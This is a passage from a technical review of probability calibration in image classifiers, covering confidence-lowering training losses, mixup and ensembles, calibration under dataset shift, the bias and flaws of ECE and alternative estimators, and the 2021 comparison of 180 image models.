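With ten classes and α = 0.1, label smoothing sets the target to 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the network outputs these values, so the top logit's lead should settle at log 91, about 4.5, whereas with ordinary labels it can grow without limit. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) that smoothing lowered ECE on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and English-to-German translation, though temperature scaling of an ordinary network did slightly better in all three cases. They also found that smoothing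 makes a network a worse teacher in knowledge distillation, where a smaller network learns to copy its outputs.

Mixup blends pairs of training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportions, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. Each training step draws the mixing proportion λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. When α is small, most values lie near 0 or 1 and the blending is slight, while α = 1 makes every proportion equally likely. In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) tested whether calibration improves because of the softer labels or because the network sees more varied images. They blended the images but gave each blend the full label of whichever image contributed more. This did not bring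 the calibration benefit of full mixup, so the benefit depends at least partly on the soft labels.

Focal loss keeps the ordinary labels and gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. If p is the probability of the true class, the loss is

−(1 − p)ᵞ log p

and γ = 0 gives back cross-entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues derived how much this changes the gradient in the last layer, which determines the size of each weight update. With γ = 3, the gradient is about 13% larger than under cross-entropy when p = 0.2, but at p = 0.9 it is only 0.4% as large. The loss is still lowest at p = 1, so the network has no softer target to settle at. Training just pushes it there much more weakly. In their preferred version, γ is 5 when p is below 0.2 and 3 otherwise.

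Entropy regularisation subtracts β times the entropy H from the usual loss, giving −log p − βH, which favours more spread-out probabilities. In *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017), a network trained with dropout on handwritten digits gave probabilities of almost exactly 0 or 1, while entropy regularisation produced a smoother spread. With ten classes, the loss on a single training example is lowest at a confidence of 0.9996 when β = 0.1, but at about 0.48 when β = 1.

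All four methods have ECE results on CIFAR-100. In the table, the first row comes from Müller and colleagues, the second from Mukhoti and colleagues and the rest from Thulasidasan and colleagues:

| Method | Network | ECE, ordinary training | ECE with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, α = 0.05 | ResNet, 56 layers | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Focal loss, γ = 5 or 3 | ResNet, 50 layers | 17.5% | 4.5% |
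| Mixup, α = 0.5 | ResNet, 18 layers | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | ResNet, 18 layers | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | ResNet, 18 layers | 4.9% | 6.6% |
| Entropy regularisation, β = 1 | ResNet, 18 layers | 4.9% | 60% |

An ECE of 60% is unusually high, but the loss formula makes it plausible. With 100 classes and β = 1, the loss is lowest at a confidence of about 0.28, while the network was right on 78% of the test images. The calibration error must be mostly underconfidence, because average overconfidence can't exceed the error rate of about 22%. A weaker penalty of β = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 also raised ECE, from 2.3% to 4.6%.

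The table also shows why the same method can look excellent in one paper and harmful in another. Every method here lowers confidence, which helped the networks that began with an ECE of 15% or more. The 18-layer ResNet had little overconfidence to remove, so stronger settings lowered its confidence too far. Its low starting ECE may be partly due to the choice of epoch, since Thulasidasan and colleagues generally reported calibration at the epoch with the best validation accuracy instead of the last one.

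### When corrections add up

Temperature scaling has less to correct in a network that has already learned to be less confident. Wang, Feng and Zhang argued in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) that this can be a disadvantage. They found that regularised networks have better-calibrated raw outputs but are harder to improve by recalibration, so an overconfident network can end up better calibrated after both are recalibrated.

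Mukhoti and colleagues' results from a year earlier support this for label smoothing but not for focal loss. They trained 11 combinations of network and dataset with each loss. Label smoothing had a lower ECE than ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 11 before temperature scaling, but a higher ECE in all 11 afterward. For a 121-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-100, scaling reduced ECE from 20.98% to 4.27% with cross-entropy, but only from 12.89% to 7.52% with label smoothing. Smoothing had removed much of the general overconfidence but left more of the uneven errors that temperature scaling can't fix. Focal loss had a lower ECE than cross-entropy in all 11 after scaling, so training for lower confidence doesn't always interfere with recalibration.

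Ensembling can also worsen calibration when the members are already well calibrated. An ensemble's confidence is the average probability that its members assign to the class the ensemble predicts. No member assigns that class a higher probability than it assigns to its own top class, so the ensemble's confidence can't exceed the members' average confidence. But the ensemble is usually more accurate than its members. If each member has 90% accuracy and 90% mean confidence, and the ensemble reaches 92% accuracy, the ensemble must be underconfident by at least 2 percentage points. If the members are overconfident, the same drop in confidence improves calibration.

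Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, measured this with wide ResNets trained with and without mixup, using α = 1. They tested ensembles of four separate networks and a cheaper design called BatchEnsemble, whose four members share most of their weights. The figures are ECE:

| Ensemble and data | Clean, no mixup | Clean, mixup | Corrupted, no mixup | Corrupted, mixup |
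|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10 | 1.8% | 6.4% | 12.9% | 9.3% |
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100 | 2.8% | 9.7% | 19.1% | 8.8% |
| Four networks, CIFAR-10 | 0.78% | 6.15% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Four networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.1% | 9.42% | 13.8% | 8.9% |

Mixup raised accuracy in every comparison, but it more than tripled ECE on clean images. Reliability diagrams showed that the mixup ensembles were more underconfident than single networks trained with mixup. Their lower confidence helped on corrupted images, where ordinary ensembles are overconfident. On ImageNet, mixup raised BatchEnsemble's ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%.

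Wen and colleagues attribute the harm to mixup's soft labels, not to data augmentation in general. Strong label smoothing harmed ensembles in the same way. AugMix, which distorts images but not their labels, mostly did not, although it raised the ECE of an ensemble of four separate networks on CIFAR-100 from 2.1% to 5.13%. They then applied mixup only to classes on which the network was currently overconfident, according to a validation set. This lowered BatchEnsemble's ECE to 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on CIFAR-100, better than without mixup. It only partly helped the ensemble of four separate networks, which still had an ECE of 5.22% on CIFAR-100.

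### 420 models on natural shifts

Most of this evidence comes from small images and artificial corruptions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, repeated the comparisons on eight tasks whose shifts arise in practice:

| Task | Classes | What changes in the shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 photographs | 17 | Subgroups within each class |
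| Entity30 photographs | 30 | Subgroups within each class |
| Wildlife camera photographs | 182 | Locations, frequency of each class |
| DomainNet | 345 | Photographs replaced by sketches, paintings, clip art and other images |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Staining at other hospitals |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanners, patients, frequency of disease |
| Retinal photographs | 5 | Equipment, patients, frequency of disease |
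| Mammograms | 4 | Scanners |

For each task, Roschewitz and colleagues trained six architectures from scratch: two ResNets, an EfficientNet, a MobileNet, a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer. They also fine-tuned four pretrained image encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, and a fifth for the medical tasks. They trained each architecture and encoder with five methods: cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation. This produced 240 models trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones. They then combined each training method with each of ten methods for recalibrating a model after training.

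Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation worked best under shift. Among models trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest shifted ECE on seven of the eight tasks, and on Living17 and Entity30 its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither method was as consistent alone. Among fine-tuned models, the combination also ranked first on six of the eight tasks.

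After recalibration, these differences mostly disappeared. No loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy, and for nearly all recalibration methods the differences between losses were not statistically significant. Label smoothing was not reliably worse after recalibration and focal loss was not reliably better, which weakens both earlier findings. Roschewitz and colleagues used one regularisation strength for all tasks, chosen for the best average in-distribution calibration. Tuning it for each task might have revealed larger differences, but a user without shifted data couldn't tune it for the shift.

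The data used for recalibration mattered more. One method, energy-based calibration, gives each image its own temperature and had achieved the best results on artificial corruptions. It is fitted partly on images unrelated to the task. To find out whether the method or the extra images produced those results, Roschewitz and colleagues used the same images to fit simpler methods, including temperature scaling. They added photographs of textures to the validation images, about one for every ten, and labelled each photograph as equally likely to belong to every class.

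Every method that used the texture photographs was better calibrated under shift than the methods without them, whatever the training loss. When all methods had the extra images, they did not differ significantly, and plain temperature scaling was at least as good as the energy-based method. The textures helped even on medical scans, which look nothing like them. A likely reason is that fitting a temperature to images with no correct class raises it, which also lowers confidence on all other images.

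This would also explain the trade-off on five of the eight tasks (Living17, Entity30, retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays), where the methods that did best under shift sometimes had a much higher ECE on in-distribution data. For fine-tuned models, temperature scaling with textures had the lowest average of in-distribution and shifted ECE on six of the eight tasks. The best choice depends on how often a user expects shifted data, so a hospital that never changes its scanner might prefer ordinary temperature scaling.

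Roschewitz and colleagues also formed ensembles of three models. These were better calibrated under shift than individual models, whichever recalibration method they used. The order of operations made a difference:

| Procedure | Calibration under shift | In-distribution calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Scale each member, then average | Better on every task | Worse on five of the eight tasks |
| Average, then scale the ensemble | Worse on every task | Better on five of the eight tasks |

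This pattern arises because averaging calibrated members produces an ensemble that tends to be underconfident on familiar data, so accuracy can fall somewhat before the ensemble becomes overconfident. Scaling the ensemble after averaging removes this margin. Adding texture photographs when recalibrating ensembles often made calibration worse, both in-distribution and under shift, probably because it lowered confidence further. Wen and colleagues found a similar compounding effect with mixup. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend textures only for single models. For ensembles, they recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each member before averaging.

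Fine-tuned models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, even when the latter used energy-based calibration. Ensembles of fine-tuned models had the best results overall. The pretrained encoders were often larger than the other networks, but size can't explain the fine-tuned models' advantage. Among models trained from scratch, ECE tended to rise with size, and when Roschewitz and colleagues compared two vision transformers of the same size, the one that started from DINOv2's pretrained weights had a lower ECE.

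The rise in ECE with size fits Carrell and colleagues' account of larger models trained on limited data, since the training sets here were fairly small (about 35,000 retinal photographs and 272,000 tissue images, for example). But the rise is weaker evidence about size itself than the 2017 sweeps, because a MobileNet and a vision transformer differ in much more than their number of weights. The evidence for pretraining is stronger, since the architecture stayed the same. Pretrained models can still need correction. Hekler and colleagues found recent ones underconfident on in-distribution data, and in the 2025 comparison, recalibration with texture photographs significantly improved the fine-tuned models under shift.

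## Bias in calibration error and the search for better metrics, from 2019

Training and recalibration methods often differ by only one or two percentage points of ECE. An ECE computed from a finite test set can be wrong by that much, and the error depends on the number of bins, the number of test items and the model's accuracy. Binning can lower the estimate by hiding miscalibration, while a small sample can raise it by making a calibrated model look miscalibrated.

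### Gaps that cancel within a bin

Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, constructed a badly miscalibrated two-class model with an ECE of almost zero. It gives 450 answers at confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 answers at confidence 0.58, all correct. The right confidences would be 0 and 1, so the true calibration error is 0.45 × 0.52 + 0.55 × 0.42 = 0.465. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 answers fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6. Their mean confidence is 0.553 and their accuracy is 0.550, so the ECE is 0.003. Twenty bins would separate the two groups and raise the ECE to 0.465.

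Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited test data, binning never overstates the true calibration error but can greatly understate it. They showed that for any choice of bins and any model whose output varies continuously, some data distribution gives a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.

They also looked for hidden error in a real 16-layer convolutional network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. After recalibrating it, they measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but at least twice as high with more bins. Some of that increase may be sampling noise, which also grows with the number of bins.

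### Noise that looks like miscalibration

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 10,000 test questions, all with confidence close to 0.75. An auditor sorts the answers into 100 equal-mass bins of 100 answers each. On average 75 answers per bin are correct, but one bin may have 71 and another 80. ECE counts these chance differences as calibration error, and because it takes absolute values, bins above and below the average don't cancel out.

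With n test items, M equal-mass bins and accuracy a in every bin, the normal approximation gives

expected ECE ≈ √(2/π) × √(a(1 − a)M / n)

For 10,000 items, this works out as follows:

| Accuracy and confidence | Expected ECE, 15 bins | Expected ECE, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.013 | 0.035 |
| 0.95 | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The true error is zero in all four cases. Quadrupling the number of test items halves these values, and quadrupling the number of bins doubles them. A real model's bins differ in accuracy, so its expected ECE is somewhat lower than these values at the same overall accuracy.

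In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues measured the bias for realistic models. For each of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, they fitted smooth curves to the distribution of confidence and to the accuracy at each level of confidence. They could then generate any number of artificial test sets whose true calibration error they knew. Equal-mass bins consistently gave less bias than equal-width bins. On the CIFAR datasets, most confidences are close to 1, so the lower equal-width bins contain few predictions and give poor estimates of accuracy.

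The bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated models, because noise can only enlarge the measured gap in a bin whose true gap is zero. In a bin with a large true gap, noise is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to enlarge it, so the effects average out. In the example with 100 bins and accuracy 0.75, raising every confidence by 0.05 would raise the expected ECE only from 0.035 to 0.055.

Small test sets therefore reveal only large errors. In another simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, with confidence spread evenly between 0 and 1, reliably detecting a calibration error of 2% required more than 10,000 items. With fewer than 500 items, the error had to exceed 10%.

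### How the number of bins can reverse a trend

A bias that was the same for every model would not affect rankings. But this one depends on accuracy, as Minderer and colleagues showed in their study of 180 image models. Let A be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let C be the confidence. In a bin with nᵢ predictions, the expected squared difference between average confidence and accuracy exceeds the true squared difference by

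(1/nᵢ) × (Var[A] + Var[C] − 2 Cov[A, C])

The variance of A is a(1 − a), which is largest at an accuracy of one half and shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 1. The covariance is positive if correct answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones in the same bin, and this reduces the bias further. Both effects usually make the bias smaller for more accurate models. With many narrow bins, confidence hardly varies within a bin, so the first term dominates.

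Take two overconfident models, each tested on 10,000 items. One has accuracy 0.75 and confidence 0.76, and the other has accuracy 0.95 and confidence 0.97. The same normal approximation gives:

| Model | True error | Expected ECE, 15 bins | Expected ECE, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.75 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.035 |
| Accuracy 0.95 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.024 |

With 15 bins, the less accurate model correctly appears better calibrated. With 100 bins, it appears worse.

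Minderer and colleagues found such a reversal in real networks when they compared BiT ResNets that differed in size and in the amount and length of pretraining. After temperature scaling, ECE on ImageNet was almost a linear function of classification error, but more accurate models looked worse calibrated with few bins and better calibrated with enough bins. A claim that calibration improves or declines with accuracy therefore needs checking at several bin counts, especially when the models differ widely in accuracy.

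### Correcting the noise

Meteorologists had already developed a correction for the noise, which Kumar and colleagues analysed for neural networks. The debiased estimator subtracts the expected contribution of noise from each bin's squared gap. For a bin with m predictions, average confidence c and observed accuracy â, it uses

(c − â)² − â(1 − â) / (m − 1)

With 100 predictions and an accuracy of 0.75, the correction is 0.0019, which matches the average squared gap that noise produces. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of test items the corrected estimator needs to be accurate grows roughly with the square root of the number of bins, whereas the number the uncorrected estimator needs grows with the number of bins. The proof covers squared gaps, and for ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, they offer a correction that worked well in experiments but lacks this guarantee.

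Roelofs and colleagues proposed using the data to choose the number of bins. Their sweep estimator keeps adding equal-mass bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. A fall suggests the bins have become too small, since more confident answers should be correct more often. In simulations based on the ten networks, the sweep estimator's average absolute bias was about 30% smaller than that of the debiased estimator with equal-mass bins. The debiased estimator did better when the simulated model was perfectly calibrated.

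A less biased estimator can also lead to a different choice of correction method. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues used ECE to choose among temperature scaling and two more flexible corrections. They selected the best method, as judged by their fitted curves, for three networks using standard ECE with 15 equal-width bins and for seven using the sweep estimator.

Neither estimator can detect gaps that cancel within a bin. Kumar and colleagues avoid that problem by changing the model instead of the metric. Their method fits a smooth correction, such as Platt scaling, then replaces each corrected confidence with the average for its bin. The model then outputs only a limited number of distinct confidences, so an auditor can measure accuracy at each one directly.

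### Class-wise error

Class-wise error also checks the probabilities of the classes that the model did not choose. It takes each class k in turn and bins the probabilities that the model gave to that class on all N inputs. It then compares each bin's average probability with the share of inputs that belong to the class:

class-wise error = (1/K) Σₖ Σ_b (n_bk / N) × |share(b, k) − prob(b, k)|

The earlier example assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to three classes that occur in shares of 0.6, 0 and 0.4. Its top-label error is zero, but its class-wise error is (0 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3 ≈ 0.27.

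A correction can look much more effective on one measure than on the other. Nixon and colleagues recalibrated an ImageNet network with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. ECE fell by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015, but the error computed separately for each predicted class fell by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. Pooling the classes hid that some were still overconfident and others underconfident.

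Class-wise error divides the same test data among many more bins, which adds noise. Its size also depends on the number of classes. The gaps for one input can't sum to more than 2, so with 1,000 classes the average can't exceed 0.002. Most of the probabilities it averages are close to zero, so Nixon and colleagues also tried versions that count only probabilities above a threshold such as 0.01.

In total they compared 32 metrics, covering every combination of five choices:

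- equal-width or equal-mass bins
- top answer only or all probabilities
- classes pooled or separate
- with or without a threshold
- absolute or squared gaps

Six of eight recalibration methods applied to one CIFAR-10 network ranked first under at least one metric. When the metric used equal-width bins, counted only top answers and treated each class separately, a class-by-class form of histogram binning ranked first by absolute gaps and last by squared gaps. Equal-mass bins made rankings more stable as the number of bins varied from 10 to 50, with an average rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.37 for equal-width bins.

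### Measures without bins

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure sorts predictions by confidence and keeps running totals of confidence and correct answers. The calibration error is the largest difference between the totals, divided by the number of predictions. In Nixon and colleagues' example, where ECE was 0.003, total confidence is 234 after the 450 wrong answers and the total of correct answers is 0. This gives an error of 0.234, revealing the miscalibration that ten bins missed. Later underconfidence can still offset some earlier overconfidence. For a model that is overconfident at every level, the measure equals the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model with 10,000 answers at confidence 0.75 would score about 0.005 by chance alone, less than half its expected ECE with 15 bins.

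Kernel measures compare predictions in pairs. If pᵢ is the confidence of answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, the squared kernel calibration error is

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yⱼ − pⱼ) K(pᵢ, pⱼ)

The kernel K gives more weight to pairs of answers with similar confidence. If a model is overconfident around 0.8, the errors yᵢ − pᵢ in that region tend to be negative, so their products tend to be positive. If the model is calibrated, the products of errors on different answers average to zero.

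Other kernel methods estimate accuracy at each level of confidence by averaging over nearby predictions, so the user must choose how wide a range to include. Roelofs and colleagues found that one such estimator had the least bias of all for perfectly calibrated models, but by far the most for models with realistic errors. Kernels can also estimate the calibration of the whole probability vector. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) notes that one such estimator converges with unlimited data, but the best kernel for a limited test set is still unknown.

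NLL and the Brier score need neither bins nor kernels, but they reflect accuracy as well as calibration. Minderer and colleagues adjusted for this by fitting a straight line that predicts each model's score from its classification error. A model's distance from the line shows whether its score is better or worse than its accuracy predicts. The adjusted scores and ECE gave similar comparisons between model families. The adjustment is rough because two models with the same accuracy can still differ in how well their confidence separates correct from incorrect answers.

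### When tiny changes in predictions cause large changes in ECE

Even when it is known exactly, the true calibration error can change sharply after a tiny change in a model's predictions. Suppose half of all inputs always belong to the positive class and the other half never do. A model that predicts 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. If its predictions shift to 0.49 for the positive inputs and 0.51 for the negative ones, its ECE rises to 0.51. If they instead shift to 0.51 for the positive inputs and 0.49 for the negative ones, its ECE is 0.49, even though the model now separates the classes perfectly.

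*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) uses the second version to show that ECE is discontinuous. Binning doesn't reliably solve the problem. With 15 equal-width bins, both predictions fall in the middle bin and ECE is zero, but with 10 bins a boundary at 0.5 separates them and ECE is 0.49. The true ECE of a real network may also greatly exaggerate how far the network is from being calibrated, because a network usually gives almost every input a slightly different probability.

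Błasiok and colleagues propose a different standard, the distance from calibration. This is the average amount by which a model's predictions would have to change to make it perfectly calibrated. In the example, moving every prediction back to 0.5 would be enough, so the distance is only 0.01 in both versions.

An auditor usually sees only predictions and labels, which are not enough to determine this distance. Błasiok and colleagues construct two cases with identical predictions and labels in which one distance is roughly the square of the other, such as 0.01 and 0.1. In general, no measure based on predictions and labels alone can estimate the distance more closely than that. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) examines a version of the distance that allows only changes based on the original prediction. For this version, telling a large value from its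 square can require a test set that grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is infeasible for images.

One measure that comes as close as this limit allows is the smooth calibration error, which tests for systematic errors assuming a pattern that changes only gradually with confidence. The kernel measure is also closely related to the distance if it uses a Laplace kernel, whose weight falls exponentially with the difference in confidence. With the common Gaussian kernel, the kernel measure can be very small for a model far from calibrated.

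For auditors who prefer bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting the bin boundaries at random and adding the bin width to the measured calibration error. Apart from sampling error, the sum can't be less than the distance from calibration. But with 15 equal-width bins, the width adds 0.067, which is more than the ECE of many networks, so the bound is too cautious to be of much use for ranking them.

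Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran proposed in 2023, turns the theory into a practical metric. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains the calculation. Each answer's error, y − p, is averaged with the errors at nearby confidences using a bell-shaped kernel, which is reflected at 0 and 1 to avoid distortion at the ends of the scale. A simple search finds the kernel width that equals the resulting smooth ECE, so the user doesn't have to choose a width. In the example with predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 in the right direction, smooth ECE is about 0.06, which is higher than the distance of 0.01 but far below the ECE of 0.49.

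The same smoothing produces a reliability diagram without bins. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) plotted both binned and smoothed reliability diagrams for its own method and found that they mostly agreed.

### New estimators in 2026

Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, explain why no estimator of ECE can work for all data. They consider squared error and a model whose predictions can take any value near some probability c. Some data distribution makes the average estimate wrong by at least c(1 − c)/2, or 0.125 when c is one half, however large the test set is. An estimator can be accurate only if the true error changes fairly smoothly with the prediction.

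Their own estimator, rankECE, sorts the predictions, multiplies each one's error by its neighbour's, and averages the products. Neighbours have nearly the same predicted probability but independent labels, so their label noise doesn't systematically add up. On average, the estimate never exceeds the true squared error, and for smooth errors the shortfall shrinks in proportion to the size of the test set.

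Avoiding bins in this way makes rankECE less precise. For a perfectly calibrated model with 10,000 predictions near 0.75, the standard deviation of rankECE is about 0.0019. A constant calibration gap of 0.043 would raise rankECE by the same amount, so it could easily miss an error of that size.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate calibration error by trying to correct it. They fit a recalibration method on part of the test data and apply it to the rest. For top-label error, only the direction of each correction matters. V-ECE counts y − p for each answer whose confidence the method would raise and p − y for each answer whose confidence it would lower. The estimate is the average of these values. Chance patterns in one part of the data don't carry over to the other, so a perfectly calibrated model gets zero on average, instead of the 0.013 or 0.035 that binned ECE gives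 in the earlier example.

V-ECE is, on average, a lower bound on the true calibration error, because the estimate is too low when the recalibration method gets some directions wrong. It can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately. On test problems based on real classifiers, with known calibration error, V-ECE was among the most accurate of 17 estimators for two-class problems and the most accurate of five for the whole probability vector. These results may not carry over to real data with more irregular errors, which the recalibration method might not learn.

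### What 102 measurements on the same networks showed

If metrics can disagree this much, published rankings of networks might depend mainly on the metric. Tao and colleagues checked this on NATS-Bench, the catalogue of small image networks used in their 2023 study. They computed five bin-based metrics with nine bin counts from 5 to 500, before and after temperature scaling, for a total of 90 measurements. They also took 12 other measurements, including kernel and Kolmogorov–Smirnov measures, NLL and the Brier score, which brought the total to 102.

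Most metrics ranked the networks similarly, despite the known flaws of ECE. This seems to conflict with Nixon and colleagues' results, but they compared eight corrected versions of a single network, which probably differed much less in calibration than thousands of separately designed networks. When the true differences are small, noise and the details of a metric can easily change the ranking.

Class-wise metrics agreed less with the other metrics. Class-wise error with equal-mass bins correlated negatively with other widely used metrics on a reduced version of ImageNet with 120 classes. Tao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 11 vision transformers and concluded that the metric may be unreliable.

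The binning is a better reason to doubt class-wise error than its disagreement with other metrics, since it is meant to measure something different. The reduced ImageNet has about 3,000 test images, or 25 per class. With 15 equal-mass bins, each bin for a class holds 200 probabilities. Nearly all of the class's images could fall in the top bin, which would then mix very different probabilities, while most other bins would contain only values close to zero.

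The number of bins affected ECE much more after temperature scaling than before it. After scaling, ECE roughly doubled at 100 bins and rose fivefold at 500, and rankings at 100 and 500 bins were almost unrelated. Scaling removes most of the real error, so noise probably makes up a larger share of what remains. The number of bins also had more influence on networks trained for 12 epochs than on networks trained for 200.

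### What an audit should report

These results suggest that an audit should state the number of test items, the number and type of bins, and whether it uses absolute or squared gaps. Equal-mass bins are the better default for top-label ECE. An audit should report results after temperature scaling for several bin counts, and a trend that reverses when the bin count changes is not evidence about the models. A debiased estimate or a measure without bins provides a further check.

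An auditor can also estimate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance. The auditor keeps the model's confidences, marks each answer correct at random with a probability equal to its confidence, computes ECE, and repeats this many times. If the observed ECE is within the usual range of these simulated values, it is not evidence of miscalibration. Resampling the test set to get a confidence interval doesn't replace this step, because it shows how much ECE varies but doesn't remove the bias.

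Audits of chat models, too, need to report accuracy alongside ECE, since accuracy can vary widely between models. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends diagrams that also show sharpness, which reflects how informative the predictions are. Smooth ECE plots without sharpness made it hard to choose between two recalibration methods. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against classification error and looked for models that no other model beat on both. Changing the ECE variant sometimes altered the calibration ranking but rarely changed which models were in that group.

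## The 2021 comparison of 180 image models

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues compared 180 older and newer image models from 16 families and found that several of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated. Many readers of the 2017 paper had concluded that calibration declines as models grow larger and more accurate. By that reasoning, the leading models of 2021 should have been badly overconfident, since they were larger and more accurate than the networks in the 2017 study. Most of these newer models were also pretrained on a much bigger dataset, and some used no convolutions.

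### Seven families and 79 test sets

The analysis concentrates on seven families:

| Family | Image network | Training before ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Early convolutional network, from 2012 | None |
| BiT | ResNet | Labelled images, up to 300 million |
| ViT | Vision transformer | Large labelled datasets |
| MLP-Mixer | Simple fully connected layers, with no convolutions or attention | Large labelled datasets |
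| ResNeXt-WSL | ResNeXt, a variant of ResNet | Social media images, with hashtags as labels |
| SimCLR | ResNet | Images without labels |
| CLIP | ResNet or vision transformer, paired with a text network | Images with captions |

All of these except CLIP, which is a zero-shot classifier because it skips this step, then learned from ImageNet's labelled training images. CLIP compares each image with a short text for every class, such as "a photo of a dog", and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. The paper's list of models has only 28 entries, so its main conclusions probably rest on far fewer than 180 models.

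Of the 79 test sets, 75 come from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation images at five strengths. Another is the uncorrupted validation set, which is the in-distribution test. The other three are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected in nearly the same way as the originals. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the ImageNet classes. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a 50-layer ResNet misclassified them.

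Minderer and colleagues computed 28 variants of their metrics and reported the main results with ECE using 100 equal-mass bins. They set aside a fifth of the validation images for temperature scaling and excluded corrupted versions of those images from the ImageNet-C tests, so that no test image had been used to set the temperature.

### Comparing models at the same accuracy

Before any correction, MLP-Mixer, ViT and BiT were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the ImageNet networks from the 2017 study. CLIP was well calibrated for its accuracy. MLP-Mixer, ViT and BiT overlapped on a plot of ECE against classification error, and it was hard to see any consistent difference between them.

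Temperature scaling removed differences in average confidence that had hidden other calibration differences between model families. After scaling, ViT had a lower ECE than BiT at any given accuracy, while SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL had a higher ECE than ResNets trained on ordinary labels. BiT followed the same trend as the 2017 ResNets, which suggests that its advantage before scaling came mostly from its average confidence. ViT and MLP-Mixer kept their advantage over older models.

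Minderer and colleagues compared whole families of models by their Pareto sets, because ranking the models by ECE alone would have been misleading. A change in size usually affects both ECE and accuracy, and the bias of binned ECE also depends on accuracy. A model belongs to a group's Pareto set if no other model in the group beats it on one measure while at least matching it on the other. Suppose model A has a classification error of 20% and an ECE of 0.018, while model B has an error of 15% and an ECE of 0.024. Each is better on one measure, so both are in the Pareto set. A third model with an error of 20% and an ECE of 0.030 would not be, because A is equally accurate and better calibrated.

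Each family had its own Pareto set for accuracy and ECE. Changing a BiT model's size moved it along the BiT set but never into the ViT set, so size could not explain the difference between the two families. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) added a far larger ViT to the same plot. This model improved on the best available combinations of accuracy and ECE, both before and after temperature scaling.

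### Larger models on familiar and unfamiliar images

Within most families, the larger models had a slightly higher ECE on in-distribution images after temperature scaling. For example, with ImageNet pretraining, the ECE was 0.0185 for BiT-R50x1, a 50-layer ResNet of normal width, and 0.0272 for BiT-R101x3, which has 101 layers, each three times as wide. ECE also rose with model size in the 2017 sweeps, though the increase here was under one percentage point and came with better accuracy. The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, whose larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues did not investigate why.

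Under distribution shift the trend reversed, and larger models were better calibrated. Accuracy and calibration also tended to improve together across models. The same reversal appears in newer models that *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* tested at several sizes, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 13 million labelled images. The table gives ECE without temperature scaling:

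| Model and test set | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | Huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.031 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-R | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| ViT, ImageNet | – | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.041 |
| ViT, ImageNet-R | – | 0.056 | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

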